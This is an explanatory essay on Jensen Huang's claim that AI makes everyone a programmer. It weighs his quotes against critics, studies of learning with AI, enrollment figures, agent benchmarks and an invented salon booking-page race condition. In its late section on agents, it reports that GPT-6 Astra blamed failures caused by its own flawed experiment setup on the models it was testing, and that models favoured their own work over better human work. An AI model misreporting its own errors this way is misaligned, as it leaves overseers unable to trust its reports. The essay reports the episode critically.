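# Jensen Huang's claim that AI makes everyone a programmer

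## What Huang said, from 2023 to 2026

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the chips that run ChatGPT and many other AI systems. He co-founded the company in 1993, and Fortune (2026) put its market value at roughly $4.7 trillion in July 2026. Since May 2023, Huang has told audiences that AI lets everyone program a computer. Since February 2024, he has also disputed the common advice that every child should learn to program. Many people took him to mean that programmers would soon have no work, which he denies.

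Programming, or coding, ordinarily means writing instructions for a computer in a formal language such as Python or C++. These languages have strict rules. A C++ compiler, the program that translates the code for the machine, will reject a file over one missing semicolon, even if the programmer's intention is obvious. Programming is only one part of software engineering, which also includes deciding what the software should do, designing it, testing it, securing it and maintaining it for years.

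A language model is an AI system that produces text or code in reply to a request. Its developers train it on very large amounts of both. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the right fragment more probable. Much of the training text includes programs alongside descriptions of what they do, in comments, manuals and forum answers, so the model learns to connect the two. Further training on requests paired with good replies teaches it to respond to a request rather than just continue the text. Someone can then type "make a page where my customers can book an appointment" and get back the code. The computer still runs a formal language, but the person no longer has to write it. However, ordinary English leaves many details unspecified, such as whether two customers can book the same hour, and the model fills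 each gap with a likely guess.

### Taipei and Dubai

Huang said "Everyone is a programmer now" on 29 May 2023, according to Fortune, in a keynote at Computex, a computer trade fair in Taipei. ChatGPT had been public for six months. Days earlier Nvidia had forecast quarterly revenue more than 50% above what analysts expected, Fortune reported at the time, and its market value was close to a trillion dollars. Huang presented a new supercomputer for building AI models and then described how such models change programming. "This computer doesn't care how you program it," he said in NBC San Diego's account, because a language model will try to work out what the person means. He said this made "the programming barrier" incredibly low and closed the digital divide.

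Two days before the keynote, Huang told students at National Taiwan University's graduation ceremony that people worried about AI taking their jobs, but that "someone who's expert with AI will".

Huang made the remark about children on 12 February 2024, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Most of the session dealt with what he calls sovereign AI, the idea that each country should build its own computing infrastructure and train models on its own language and data. His interviewer, Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, then asked what people should learn and how they should educate their children. Huang warned that his answer would sound like the opposite of what people feel. He said that for ten or fifteen years almost everybody on a stage like this one had called it vital that children learn computer science and had said that everybody should learn to program, but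 that "in fact, it's almost exactly the opposite."

The fullest record of Huang's answer is *Full Interview*, a machine-made transcript from the transcription company Fireflies. It garbles some names (Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist, appears as "Andrew Eng"), so its wording needs checking. Nvidia's own account of the session also has "almost exactly the opposite", but the next sentence differs slightly. In the transcript, Huang says his industry's job is to create computing technology "such that nobody has to program", which means people will not need to program at all. Nvidia has "computing technologies that nobody has to program", which means only that people will not need to program these particular machines. The organisers' press release, World Governments Summit's *Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA* (2024), is looser than both and drops the "almost", quoting him as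 saying "the opposite is true".

The opposite of "it is vital that children learn to program" could mean that learning it is not vital, or that children should not learn it. Huang was talking about necessity, since all three versions include some form of "has to", which favours the milder reading.

In the same answer, Huang said that now the technology divide has closed, people who know how to solve a problem in digital biology, teaching, manufacturing or farming can use computers to solve it themselves. He called it "vital that we upskill everyone", and expected people to find the process delightful. When Al Olama asked which university degree to choose, Huang still favored a technical subject. He said that if he were starting again he would study human biology, because biology was about to become a field of engineering as well as a science.

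Press coverage turned the answer into something closer to "children should not learn to code". A month later, Moore's TechRadar article *Nvidia CEO says don't give up learning new skills* covered Huang's comments about the supposed "death of coding". Moore fairly summarized Huang as saying that young people should not necessarily see coding as a vital skill, but also had him saying that people should invest the time they would have spent on coding in expertise in farming, biology, manufacturing or education. In the Dubai transcript, Huang said that experts in those fields can now use computers without programming them, but he did not tell anyone to drop programming to become such an expert. Nvidia's own write-up described the old advice to study computer science and then added "No longer", so the harsher reading did not start with unfriendly reporters.

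### How the position developed

*NVIDIA GTC 2024* (Crouse, 2024) reports that journalists asked Huang whether programming would remain a useful skill at a press session on 19 March 2024, during Nvidia's GTC conference in San Jose. He said that people ought to learn all kinds of skills, and listed programming with juggling, the piano and calculus. Programming was "not going to be essential for you to be a successful person", he said, but he told anyone who wanted to learn it to "please do because we're hiring programmers". He said everyone would need prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests to an AI. He did not think this was difficult, and said that his wife prompt-engineers him whenever she talks to him.

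In June 2025, at London Tech Week, he called AI "the great equaliser" and said that the new programming language was "human". Few people know Python and most do not know C++, he said, but everybody knows "human". Digital Watch reported in *Nvidia's Huang* that his example was asking an AI for a poem in the style of Shakespeare and then asking it to do better. That produces no software, so "programming" here meant giving a computer any instruction that it carries out. He was blunter that summer about professional programmers, telling the All-In podcast that none in future would be able to "hold their own typing by themselves", a remark that PC Gamer recalled a year later.

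By 2026, Huang was citing a new kind of product, the coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, write code, run it and use any errors to try again without a person typing each step. At a conference in May 2026, he described Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, as the first such system to do really productive work (Milken Institute, 2026). He said that coding is "the codification of something you want to automate" and that every company has things it wants to automate.

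He had gone further in March, when the interviewer Lex Fridman asked him whether the number of programmers in the world might rise. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he said yes, because coding "as of today, is simply specifying", that is, telling the computer what to build. A specification describes what a program must do, in formal or ordinary language. Huang estimated how many people can write one: "I think we just went from 30 million to probably 1 billion." He said every carpenter would be a coder and, with AI, also an architect.

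This changes more than who is called a programmer. A carpenter knows which drawings a client will understand and which joints will fail. A hired programmer doesn't, so the carpenter has to explain it all and finds out weeks later what got lost. If the carpenter can describe the tool to an AI, try it the same afternoon and say what is wrong with it, most of that explaining is unnecessary. Huang also treats deciding how much to specify as a skill. He told Fridman that he deliberately leaves his own strategy loose so that Nvidia's 43,000 people can improve on it, and that someone working with AI must likewise decide how much to prescribe. When Fridman said that he still saw value in learning programming languages and the design of large software systems, Huang agreed.

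### Tasks, jobs and radiologists

In the same interview, Huang said the number of software engineers at Nvidia would grow. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company plans to reach 75,000 employees over the next decade, about double its current workforce. That total includes all staff, not just engineers.

His reason is a distinction between a task and a job. A task is one activity in someone's work, such as typing code, while the job is the purpose for which the employer pays that person. "I wanted my software engineers to solve problems," he told Fridman, adding that he did not care how many lines of code they wrote. He made the argument most fully in July 2026 at Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*, Fortune). He argued that automating a task lets each engineer get more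 done, so companies can afford to build more of their "backlog of ideas". In his account, they then hire more people because those projects still require work that AI does not do. "If we can automate away the task of programming," he said, "we could hire more software engineers to do more things."

Huang often uses radiology as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years software would read scans better than they did. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly. Huang says that software overtook people at reading images around 2019 or 2020, but the number of radiologists still grew. By his account, hospitals could process scans faster and admit more patients, so they needed more staff to look after them. Quiroz-Gutierrez checked the numbers. One study in the *Journal of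 the American College of Radiology* found about 12% more practising radiologists in 2022 than in 2010, and another projects a further rise of 25.7% to 40.3% by 2055, depending on whether the number of training posts keeps growing.

The figures refute the forecast that the radiology profession would vanish, but they give much less support to Huang's account of why it grew. By his own dating, software could not outread a radiologist for most of the years from 2010 to 2022, so AI can hardly have driven most of that growth. Radiologists also consult with other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures, so they would still have plenty to do if software read the scans. Whether software engineers are in the same position depends on how much unmet demand companies have for software, and on how much agents eventually take over beyond the typing. Huang is confident about both, but he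 told Fridman that "if your job is the task," you are very likely to face disruption.

He maintained this position for the rest of the summer. In July he said that Nvidia's engineers now prefer building agents to writing Python, and likened coding to mere typing, the Taiwanese site TechNews (2026) reported in *黃仁勳：輝達工程師更愛開發 AI 代理，勝過寫 Python 程式*. He also updated his advice to students in the Startup School talk. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reports in *英伟达差点破产后，黄仁勋悟出了创业最重要的一课* that Huang said agents will do the simple work of writing code by hand, called systems thinking the new programming, and recommended physics, chemistry, biology and computer engineering. He added that software engineering jobs were growing by 10% a year.

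In September, at the All-In Summit, he recalled that when he left university, engineers had to build the computer before anyone could write software for it. "There was engineering before typing," he said, and he expected a great deal of engineering after it too. The Chinese portal Sina printed those words in English in *黄仁勋：90%代码由AI生成并没有发生* (新浪网, 2026), along with his comment that a forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code had proved wrong. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that later that month he complained to the journalist Ezra Klein that alarming predictions could frighten young people away from college. People who heard his Dubai answer as a warning against computer science might make a similar complaint about him.

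### Three claims

Three different claims run together in arguments about Huang, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Huang plainly claims that anyone can now get software made by asking for it. He said so in Taipei in 2023 and has repeated it every year since.

He also claims that learning to program is no longer vital. This does not follow from easy access to software, since a person may be able to ask for a program but not be able to tell whether it is safe to use. Huang's claim is limited to what everybody needs in order to do well. He accepts that some people will still want to program, and he would like to hire some of them.

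The claim that programmers will no longer be needed comes from Huang's readers rather than from Huang himself. His firmest denial came in a June 2026 Fox News interview, transcribed as *Jensen Huang: AI's impact will be 'largely wonderful'* (2026). He said the notion that AI would by now have eliminated software engineers' jobs, and that nobody should enter the field, was "completely wrong".

Huang gave no date or measure for any of these claims. In Dubai he said his industry still had to create a world where nobody has to program, then immediately said that everybody in the world was now a programmer. He has never said what kind of software an untrained person should be able to get, how reliable it must be, or who should judge. His March 2026 figure of a billion coders was a spoken estimate, qualified with "I think" and "probably".

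The definition he gave that month makes the claim about access much easier to satisfy. If coding means specifying, then someone who describes an app to an AI has coded, even if the app loses customers' bookings. The definition also makes his "yes" to Fridman less informative, because we can't infer from a billion people being able to describe a program how many will earn a living making programs. Huang does not keep to the definition. In March he said a billion people could now code, but by July he was describing programming as a task to "automate away".

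## Why engineers and teachers objected

A clip of Huang's Dubai answer, about a minute long, began spreading on social media on 24 February 2024, twelve days after he gave it. The clip ended with his call to upskill everyone, so viewers did not hear him go on to favor a technical degree. Engineers were arguing about it within two days. Educators replied over the next sixteen months, though the later replies did not name Huang and addressed the general advice not to learn coding.

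### Earlier predictions that coding would end

Patrick Moorhead, a technology industry analyst, responded that he had heard "XYZ will kill coding" for over 30 years, "yet we still don't have enough programmers". According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says kids shouldn't learn to code*, he listed several languages and tools that people had expected to end coding. He compared AI to desktop publishing, which he thought had expanded creativity rather than killed it.

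The prediction is older than Moorhead's 30 years. In the 1960s Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote that "the programming occupation" was far more likely to "become extinct" than to become all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. Andrew Ng quotes him in *Learn the Language of Software* (2025) and points out that programmers were then moving from punched cards to keyboards, which made it a better time to start programming than before.

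Programming in something like English is not new. In 1963 H. J. Gawlik described MIRFAC, a compiler based on standard mathematical notation and plain English. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to its resemblance to English. He wrote that someone who understood the problem but knew nothing about programming would be "misled by the familiarity of the characters and the words" and would probably approve the program as soon as they recognized the problem.

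Demand for programmers did grow through all this, but the tools still required programmers to use them. MIRFAC's English was a formal language in familiar words, and a user had to learn which phrases the compiler accepted. Someone with training had to put the customer's request into that form, and as tools reduced the work involved, more requests became worth programming. A language model takes the customer's own sentence and does much of the translating itself, so the history is a weaker guide to future demand than Moorhead suggests. Moorhead was also arguing against a claim Huang denies, and both men expect AI to let more people program.

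### Dijkstra's case against plain English

Dijkstra returned to the subject in the late 1970s with *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a short note that programmers still argue about. He was answering people who blamed formal languages for making programming hard and wanted machines that would understand ordinary speech. Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is itself work, so the choice of interface affects the total amount of work, and a bad choice can leave both sides with more to do.

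His evidence was the history of mathematics. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because the Greeks worked in words and pictures, and that algebra in the Muslim world died out when mathematicians there returned to prose after a timid attempt at using symbols. He credited Western Europe's further progress to the notation of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole.

"Twice a number plus three" can mean 2x + 3 or 2(x + 3), and a reader may not notice the ambiguity. Anyone who writes it in symbols has to pick one meaning. A few rules simple enough for a schoolchild to apply then determine which steps may follow. For this reason Dijkstra called formal symbols a privilege rather than a burden. He wrote that the naturalness of ordinary language comes down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". One paragraph of history can't show that notation, rather than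 some other change, made the difference in Europe, but the point about ambiguity doesn't depend on it.

In *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, the programmer Vivek Haldar quotes this argument and rejects it as a case against vibe coding, making software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code without reading it. One reason to agree with Haldar is that the model still writes code in a formal language for the computer to run. The model can also ask whether two customers may book the same hour, or guess that they may not. If the guess is wrong, the owner of the business can correct it after trying the page.

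Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". They took decades to make but turned out to be easy to use. He was still right to worry about hidden nonsense, because users can correct a machine's wrong guess about what they meant only if they notice it.

### What people learn by programming

Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, granted in *You Think AI Will Render Coding Redundant?* (2024) that AI lets specialists without programming training produce working programs. But he argued that those programs may run flawlessly in the situations the user described and fail in the many the user never thought of. Foreseeing such situations takes what he calls computational thinking: breaking a problem into manageable parts, finding the general principle in particular cases, and designing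 a procedure that works for all of them. He considers this the real content of a computing education, and advised students to combine it with a second field.

The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity that promotes computing education, argues that pupils should write code themselves. In its paper *Why kids still need to learn to code*, Colligan, Griffiths and Cucuiat (2025) say that pupils learn from the difficulty of turning a thought into rigid logic. A child who programs a game to end "when the player loses" has to decide what losing is, and finds out straight away if the rule doesn't work. The paper compares coding to writing stories, which teachers still ask pupils to do although AI can write them. It also makes the political argument that people who have written a few conditions and loops are more likely to question a decision by software that turned down their application, because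 they know somebody built it.

Ng once needed AI-generated pictures for an online course, but his requests gave poor results. A collaborator who had studied art history did much better because he could name a historical style, a palette or an artist. Ng believes that people who know some code can direct a coding model in the same way. He predicted that advice not to learn to code would be seen as "some of the worst career advice ever given".

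Other engineers partly agreed with Huang. TechSpot reported that John Carmack, the programmer known for the games Doom and Quake, wrote on 26 February 2024 that coding "was never the source of value" and that problem solving is the core skill. He thought the discipline and precision of traditional programming would remain valuable but would no longer be a barrier to entry. The same day, the user theodp posted Huang's words on Slashdot, a technology forum, under the title *Nvidia CEO Says Kids Shouldn't Learn To Code*. One reader there called coding "a shop class, not a core class". He would let every child try it, as they might try metalwork, and teach more to those who liked it.

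That is a good answer to the claim that everyone needs programming to think clearly. Schools can also teach children to break down a problem in mathematics or science. Colligan and colleagues call coding the most effective way they know to develop computational thinking, but they don't compare it with the alternatives.

That answer is weaker when it comes to judging what a machine has produced. Another Slashdot reader said that he uses compilers but also knows machine language, so he can find faults and security holes. A third replied that companies already build most products from components they did not write. Someone answered that a programmer can still open one of those components and fix it, which would be impossible if nobody knew how to code. This shows that society needs some people who read code well, which Huang accepts, but not that every child must become one of them.

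### Huang's financial interest

One Slashdot reader wrote, "Company heavily invested in selling chips to power AI suggests AI can do everything." In March 2024 TechSpot put Nvidia's share of the market for high-end AI hardware at around 80% and found it hard to view Huang as unbiased. Demand for that hardware grows each time someone asks a model for a program instead of writing it themselves.

Huang would have a reason to make his claim even if it were false, so his word alone is weak evidence. But his motive doesn't make the claim false, and it can be tested by seeing whether a florist, for example, can get a working booking page by asking for one. Huang's critics have interests too, so evidence from either side is stronger when it goes against the interest of whoever publishes it. Ng's letter advertises a course on building apps with coding agents, and the Raspberry Pi Foundation exists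 to teach young people computing.

### Studies of learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomized experiment at Anthropic in which AI help left programmers knowing less. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had little to gain from this finding. They recruited 52 people who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half could consult a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

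The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. If the assistant made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred. The assistant saved about two minutes, which could easily be chance. The quiz gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The unaided programmers had run into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by fixing them on their own.

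Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took its code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
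| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions might have scored well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the task. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Anthropic expects coding agents to affect learning more than this chat assistant did. The experiment is good evidence about working programmers picking up a new tool in an hour, but much less direct evidence about children.

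Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested less experienced programmers. They gave three introductory C tasks to computer science students at the University of New South Wales and analyzed the results of 55. Students with ChatGPT scored 89%, against 69% for students with ordinary web search. When asked afterwards about the tasks and their own solutions, the ChatGPT group recalled less (41% against 53%), and the gap was about the same two days later. They considered 45% of their submitted code their own work, against 81% in the other group. The recall gap probably overstates the difference in programming knowledge, because some questions were about details of the submitted code, which people remember better if they wrote it.

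Results from longer courses look less alarming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) pooled ten studies covering 1,069 learners, mostly in university or school programming courses. Students who had learned with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't when they could use it in the exam, a large effect, but about the same (−0.06) when they couldn't. On average, then, these students learned about as much with AI as without it, and their higher marks depended on still having it. The studies date from 2023 to 2025, before most students had AI agents.

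AI can also help people learn, at least outside programming. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it in at most 35 minutes. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who had it write for them had lost their advantage by the second session. This fits the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's table. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces, fits it too. Users who showed signs of letting AI replace practice tended to improve more slowly, except among elite competitors. The Codeforces results are correlations, but they cover years of practice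 instead of an hour.

New programmers describe the problem in similar terms. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed thirteen interns and junior developers in Brazil. Most said they learned less deeply with AI, and their main rule was to use it where they could check the result. "I only use AI for things I already know how to do," one said. Another, working on a financial project, had let AI implement a business rule he didn't understand. The client found the mistake, and the team had to undo the work.

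Bastos and Ribeiro call the juniors' position a formative paradox because employers now want people who can judge code, but juniors used to learn to do that by writing the code that AI now writes. The interviewers found many of the thirteen juniors through personal contacts, and nearly all of them said that AI makes people dependent but denied that it had happened to them, so their accounts of themselves should be read with some caution. Still, their rule bears on Huang's claim, because a person with no training who asks for an app is relying on AI for the kind of work these juniors try not to give it.

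### Curricula and enrollments

In 2024 Code.org, the best-known American campaign for coding in schools, was lobbying to make computer science a high school graduation requirement in all 50 states. By June 2026 it had changed its name to CodeAI. Its chief executive, Karim Meghji, told Education Week (2026) that it was moving from computer science to a broader field in which AI and data science are increasingly important. Its founder, Hadi Partovi, says on the CodeAI website that students will either understand the systems shaping their world "or be shaped by them". He is making the Raspberry Pi Foundation's political argument with less emphasis on writing code. CodeAI now partly accepts Huang's view of programming, but still holds that children need to know how computers work.

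American students have moved further away from computer science. Enrollment in the major at four-year colleges fell 8.1% in autumn 2025, the largest one-year drop of any major since at least 2020, according to Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*. National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that the decline continued in spring 2026, with enrollment down 8.4% at four-year institutions and 11.2% at two-year colleges, while total undergraduate enrollment rose 1.3%. In high schools, about 163,000 students took the broader of the two Advanced Placement computer science exams in 2026, down from 175,261 in 2024, according to the newsletter techunpacked, which also reports a steeper fall in the number taking the exam that requires programming in Java.

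These figures don't show that students are taking Huang's advice. At Princeton, computer science fell from first to fourth among engineering majors. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends* reports the department's explanation that much of the earlier growth came from a belief that the degree all but guaranteed a job. Students who leave because they no longer believe this are making a judgment about employment, not about whether programming is worth knowing.

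AI is not the only cause of falling enrollment. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers university computing departments, new computer science enrollments fell 12.9% at bachelor's level and 15% at doctoral level. Total master's enrollment fell even more sharply, and the association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely reasons. Across all the computing fields surveyed, new bachelor's enrollment was roughly level, up 1.2%, which suggests that some students chose a neighboring subject such as computer engineering. The number of computing bachelor's degrees awarded still rose 11.9% in 2025, because the unusually large classes admitted four or five years earlier were finishing.

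## Can people without training now make working software?

Huang says that someone who never takes a programming course can get software by asking for it. When he first said this, in May 2023, AI tools mostly helped people who could already program. The tools have changed a great deal since then, but most of the evidence about how well they work comes from tests of the models, not of untrained people using them.

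### From suggested lines to agents

GitHub Copilot, which went on general sale in June 2022, was the best-known AI coding tool when Huang spoke. It worked inside a programmer's editor. When the programmer typed a comment or the first line of a function, Copilot suggested the lines most likely to follow, which the programmer could accept by pressing one key. This saved typing and looking things up, but the programmer still had to know which file to open, what the function was for and whether the suggestion was right.

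With ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and improved the following March with its GPT-4 model, a person could describe a web page and get all the code for it, without starting from a half-written program. They then had to save the code in the right files, install whatever it depended on, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. A patient beginner could get a small page working this way, but beginners often got stuck on anything larger, because the model had no access to their machine and its explanations of errors there were only guesses.

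Coding agents took over the copying and pasting. The start-up Cognition presented one called Devin in March 2024, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its Codex agent that May. An agent is a language model with an ordinary program around it, called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a list of commands it can use, such as reading, changing or running a file. The model usually writes a short plan and then its first command. The scaffold carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. If a test fails, the result includes the error message, so the model can edit the file and run the test again.

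AI companies also train models for this kind of work through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm. Agents have therefore become very good at producing code that passes a check, but someone still has to make sure the check covers what the customer needs.

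App builders such as Replit Agent (September 2024) and Lovable (November 2024) let people use an agent through a web page and supply the database and hosting, so the user never has to open a file. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025. That November, Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, said the company had nearly eight million users, who were starting about 100,000 projects a day. The figures include professional programmers and people who tried it once, and they don't show how many of the projects anyone still uses. Eight million is under 1% of the billion coders Huang estimates, though anyone with a chatbot can also ask for code.

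### A booking page that double-books

In an invented example, a salon owner with one stylist asks an agent for a page where customers can book appointments, with one customer per slot. The agent builds a calendar, a form and a database. She books 10:00 on Tuesday, and when she tries to book it again, the page shows that the slot is taken. She then puts the link on the salon's website.

Before saving a booking, the code checks the database for an existing appointment at that time. If two customers request the same time in the same second, both checks can find it free, and the code then saves both appointments.

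| Time | First customer's request | Second customer's request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Looks up 10:00 and finds it free | |
| 5 ms | | Looks up 10:00 and finds it free |
| 12 ms | Saves the booking | |
| 18 ms | | Saves the booking |

Both customers get a confirmation. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which step happens first. The owner could not have found it by testing the page by herself, since her second attempt always came several seconds after her first. Clearer English would not have helped much either, because she stated the rule, the agent interpreted it correctly, and the code follows it almost every time.

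The agent can repair this with a short database rule that blocks a second appointment with the same stylist and start time. The database applies the rule when it saves an appointment, so one request succeeds and the other gets an error. The page then has to turn that error into a polite message offering other times. If appointments vary in length, the rule has to compare whole periods rather than start times, because a 90-minute coloring at 10:00 overlaps with a haircut at 10:30.

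The owner can get the problem fixed without knowing any of this, but she does need to ask what happens if two people book at the same moment. She can then have the agent send twenty bookings for one slot at once and check the calendar to see if only one got through. She could also ask what else might go wrong with real customers and have the agent test each possibility. This partly answers Hahn's objection that untrained people fail to foresee unusual situations, because a model trained on decades of programmers' mistakes can list many of them, though the owner still has to think to ask.

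Double booking is a textbook problem, so a strong agent of late 2026 may well prevent it without being told to. But the main tests of agents measure how often they finish a task, not how often they prevent such problems unprompted. There is some evidence that agents miss their own faults. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set up to test other models. It allowed those models too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, when its own setup had caused them.

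For a small salon, a leaked customer list is more serious than a double booking, and the owner can't see either fault by using the page. With some app builders, the visitor's browser connects directly to the database, and only the database's access rules stop a stranger from reading every customer's name and phone number. In spring 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps made with Lovable and found that 170 of them, about 10%, exposed users' data. The rate may be lower now because app builders have since moved to much stronger models.

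Older error rates are an even weaker guide. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models wrote incorrect code 31% to 65% of the time. That research used data from February 2024, when few programmers had an agent that could run its code and repair it.

### How far agents get on their own

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how much agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it under the name "time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent, several times each, and fits a curve to the results:

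p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

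In March 2025 the best model that Kwa and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about twelve. By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and the plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

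A freelancer could probably build a simple booking page in less than 27 hours, which is more than three working days, so a page like that is well within what the best agents can do. But an agent succeeds only half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and most customers would want better odds. If β were 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours.

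Trying again doesn't always help. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An untrained user whose request is like the tasks it always failed could retry many times without success.

METR's specific time horizons are also much less certain than the finding that agents are improving fast. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the newest one anywhere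 from 12 to 62 hours.

METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, but customers rarely provide either. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on a test. The salon's page would pass a test that made one booking at a time, but it would fail a review by someone who considered what happens when several customers book at once on a busy evening.

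The commentator Ramez Naam thinks such gaps are enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research work inside their own companies. He extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from the benchmark scores, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (roughly twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly nine minutes). Naam discusses the objection that some real research tasks may be impossible for anyone, and a booking page is far more routine than AI research. His comparison weakens forecasts about automating research more than it weakens Huang's claim about access, but it shows how much a score can depend on who chose and tidied the tasks.

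### Ordinary work and ordinary users

To avoid tidy tasks, the research group Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research. It graded the results by hand against what it expects of an employee. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work, and a person must find each mistake before anyone can fix it.

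Newer models did better, though unevenly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Fable 5.2 at 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%. None of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people. An owner who wants to know whether an agent's page is any good therefore has more reason to trust a test whose result she can see than the agent's opinion.

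Epoch's standard is demanding, and much of its work has little to do with programming. Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined tasks, including coding, than at open-ended ones. They had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. METR found a similar divide. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful.

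In both sets of tests, specialists chose the tasks and judged the results. There is less evidence about inexperienced users. Bergh and Vassar's beginners did much better on small C tasks with ChatGPT than with web search, so AI does help people with little training produce working code. But those students knew some programming and had exact instructions, and someone else marked their answers. A salon owner has to write the instructions and check the software herself.

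She also has an advantage over a hired programmer, because she is her own client. When AI got a financial rule wrong for one of Bastos and Ribeiro's junior developers, the client noticed. If the salon owner's page offers appointments on Mondays, when the salon is closed, she will notice at once and can have it corrected in a minute. Many faults in small business software are mistakes about the business, and this is the strongest evidence for Huang's carpenter example. But her knowledge of hairdressing doesn't help with simultaneous requests or database access rules, which she never sees.

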